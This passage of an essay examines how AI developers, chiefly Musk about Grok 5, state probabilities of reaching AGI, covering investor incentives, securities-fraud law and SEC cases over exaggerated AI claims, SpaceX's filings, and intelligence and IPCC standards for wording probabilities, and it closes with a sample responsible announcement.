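Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. If these results carry over to AI, a developer who makes up a probability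 of reaching AGI is more likely to be misled by it than the people who hear it.

### Who gains from a number

Even a small claimed chance of AGI can greatly raise a company's valuation. Suppose an investor thinks that an AI company is worth $2 trillion if its next model is AGI and $100 billion if it isn't. At a 2 percent chance of AGI, the company is worth $138 billion. At 10 percent, it is worth $290 billion. A founder who persuades this investor to accept the higher figure more than doubles the investor's valuation, even though a 10 percent chance means the model probably won't be AGI.

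Musk's AI business needs money. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $818 million and spent $7.7 billion on capital projects (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Bloomberg Government reports that SpaceX marketed itself to investors as an AI business and attributed 93 percent of its potential market to AI (*SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market*, 2026). Axios concluded from the prospectus that the share sale depended heavily on expectations of future growth rather than on the current business (*SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026).

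Hiring is another incentive. SpaceX told investors that a tight labor market had hurt its recruiting, particularly in AI, and many researchers would like to work at a company that is about to reach AGI. Forecasts can also influence policy. Anthropic put its forecast of powerful AI at the center of its advice to the White House, and an early date makes its recommendations more urgent.

Developers can also gain from sounding cautious. A low figure is less embarrassing if the model disappoints, and a company that plays down AGI may attract less attention from regulators. Sam Altman's description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" could serve that purpose and also be sincere. Because developers can benefit from giving a high figure, a low figure or none at all, knowing that they had an incentive does very little to explain their choice.

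Comparing what the same person says to different audiences is more informative. Musk was more cautious in front of investors at the Baron conference than he had been on X. If his figures were mainly a way to raise money, he should have been most optimistic with investors. His caution counts against the simplest version of the fundraising explanation, though he may have been more careful there because investors can sue.

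There is little evidence that AGI claims move markets. xAI had no public share price in October 2025, so nobody could measure a price reaction to Elon Musk's 10 percent estimate. Benzinga reported his earlier "has a chance" remark under the ticker symbol of Tesla, a different company, and changed the wording to "can". The article shows how such a remark reaches people who trade shares, but not that any of them acted on it.

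Other cases show that an effect on share prices is plausible. In August 2018 Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, with "funding secured", and the shares closed about 11 percent higher that day. He and Tesla later paid $20 million each to settle with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), although a jury in a separate shareholder lawsuit found them not liable. Unlike a probability of AGI, however, his post gave investors a specific share price.

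Labels alone can move share prices too. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied companies that changed to internet-related names during the dot-com boom. The companies' shares outperformed by about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business they did online. If investors react to "AGI" as they did to ".com", an announcement could raise a developer's share price even if nobody knows what it means. But those were mostly small companies at the height of a bubble, and the same effect on a company worth over a trillion dollars would be very surprising.

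The evidence on policy is weaker still. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI plan. The final plan, published in July 2025, matched Anthropic's position on some points, including the need for more electricity for data centers. Other companies had asked for this too, so the overlap doesn't show that a forecast for late 2026 or early 2027 changed anyone's mind.

### The case for giving a number

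Musk's 10 percent was still an improvement on his earlier "has a chance", which fits any probability above zero. Once he had given a figure, people could ask why "will be AGI" expressed so much more certainty, and why he hadn't revised the figure a year later.

Numerical probabilities can also convey information that words lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the ranges that common phrases such as "unlikely" stand for. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

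Those forecasters answered many questions with clear outcomes and learned how accurate they had been. Musk has given one percentage, for an event without agreed criteria, so there is no reason to think he could tell a 10 percent chance from a 5 or 20 percent one. His number is still useful because others can dispute it. If he thinks the chance is somewhere between 3 and 25 percent, he can give that range, which would still be far more useful than "soon".

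### When a forecast can be fraud

United States law makes it illegal to mislead investors about something important in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and how much it would affect the company. Even a 10 percent chance of AGI could easily be important enough, since AGI would matter so much to the company's value.

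Being wrong about the future is not fraud, however. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. It protects a company from investors' lawsuits in either of two ways:

- The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and accompanies it with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
- The investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

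The second protection is very strong for a claim about AGI, because investors would have to prove that Musk knew the chance wasn't 10 percent. That would be hard without a message in which he gave someone else a different figure.

The safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so it did not cover xAI when Musk made his estimate in October 2025. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX was preparing one in April 2026, when Musk reportedly posted "Grok 5 is AGI". SpaceX now files regular reports, so a new estimate from him could be covered. The safe harbor does not apply to cases that the SEC brings.

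Even without the safe harbor, investors who sued would face the rules on opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Musk's 10 percent figure, which he called "my estimate", is plainly an opinion. If xAI's engineers had told him the day before that training had failed, and he had posted the figure anyway, he could have been liable for misleading investors.

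"Grok 5 is AGI" is worded as a statement about the present, not a forecast. A company might defend such a claim as "puffery", a boast so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Courts accept this defense for phrases such as "world-class", and a judge might accept it for AGI because the term has no agreed definition. The vagueness that prevents outsiders from checking an AGI claim would then protect the company that made it. A company that published a definition and a test result would be easier to sue if it had lied.

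The SEC's cases over false AI claims fit this pattern. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into its investment models when it did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by describing purchases as automated when contractors were completing them by hand.

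All of these cases concerned what a product already did, which investigators could check by looking at computer records or counting the workers. None depended on whether a system was intelligent enough or how likely it was to become so. A developer that invented test results for a model would face much greater legal risk than one that was merely too optimistic about AGI.

### What SpaceX tells investors

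SpaceX's June 2026 registration statement describes Grok 5 in far more restrained terms than Musk's posts do. The prospectus summary mentions the model in parentheses, as an example of what the company uses its computing power for. The glossary has no entry for AGI, though it defines "Kardashev Type II", a civilization that uses all the energy of its star.

SpaceX goes further in the risk factors, warning that the commercial value of the most advanced AI models "remains largely unproven". It also warns that nobody knows how long models will keep improving with more computing power, data and size. Musk's main public argument for Grok 5 is its size, so the second warning applies directly to the reasoning behind his optimism, though SpaceX doesn't mention his estimate there.

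These warnings don't necessarily reflect the company's true opinion any better than the posts do. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) points out that the law requires risk factors, and that they also shield companies from liability. Lawyers therefore have reason to list every danger they can think of, however unlikely. A risk factor has no probability attached, so investors can't tell whether SpaceX thinks there is a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance that bigger models will stop getting much better.

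SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended in September, invokes the 1995 act and lists subjects of its forward-looking statements, including its rockets, a possible combination with Tesla, and its ability to make money from "SI products", presumably short for Super Intelligence. AGI isn't on the list, though the list is not meant to be complete. SpaceX also says it doesn't intend to update its forecasts unless the law requires it, so investors will have to wait for Musk to post again to learn whether the 10 percent still stands.

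### What a responsible announcement would contain

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists also have to give probabilities for events that will happen once or not at all, and both have written rules for doing so. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence agencies, assigns a range to each of seven phrases. It defines "very unlikely" as a 5 to 20 percent chance, while the IPCC uses the same phrase for anything up to 10 percent. The probability Musk gave for Grok 5 being AGI counts as "very unlikely" under both standards.

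A developer could give both a phrase and a number, as in "very unlikely (10 percent)". Experiments on IPCC reports suggest that people understand this better than the phrase alone. Including the phrase also makes readers less likely to mistake the number for good odds.

Both sets of rules also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the estimate. Someone can be very confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads but have almost no confidence in an estimate that a startup has a 50 percent chance of surviving. The IPCC rates its confidence by how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees, and gives a probability only when it can quantify the uncertainty. It might well decline to give one for an unfinished model and an undefined threshold. A developer who still gives a number should at least add that confidence in it is low.

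Under the intelligence directive, analysts should distinguish evidence from assumptions, explain how a judgment has changed, and identify developments that would alter it. Applying this to "and rising" would mean giving the previous figure, the reason for the increase, and a result that would lower the estimate, such as a score no better than Grok 4's on an unpublished test.

An AI company needs one more rule, because its leaders profit from the outcome in a way that intelligence analysts usually don't. The announcement should disclose the speaker's financial interest and make clear whether the estimate is personal or the company's. Together with the rewritten claim, which fixes the model, the test and the deadline, it might begin like this:

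> Grok 5 is very unlikely to be AGI. I put the chance at 10 percent, up from 5 last month, because an early version did better than we expected on tests it had not seen. This is my own guess, not a calculation by xAI, and I have little confidence in it. I own a large share of the company.

The 5 percent and the early test result are invented for the example. The warning that the model will probably fall short comes early because many outlets will quote only the first sentence or two. A journalist in a hurry is then more likely to report it.
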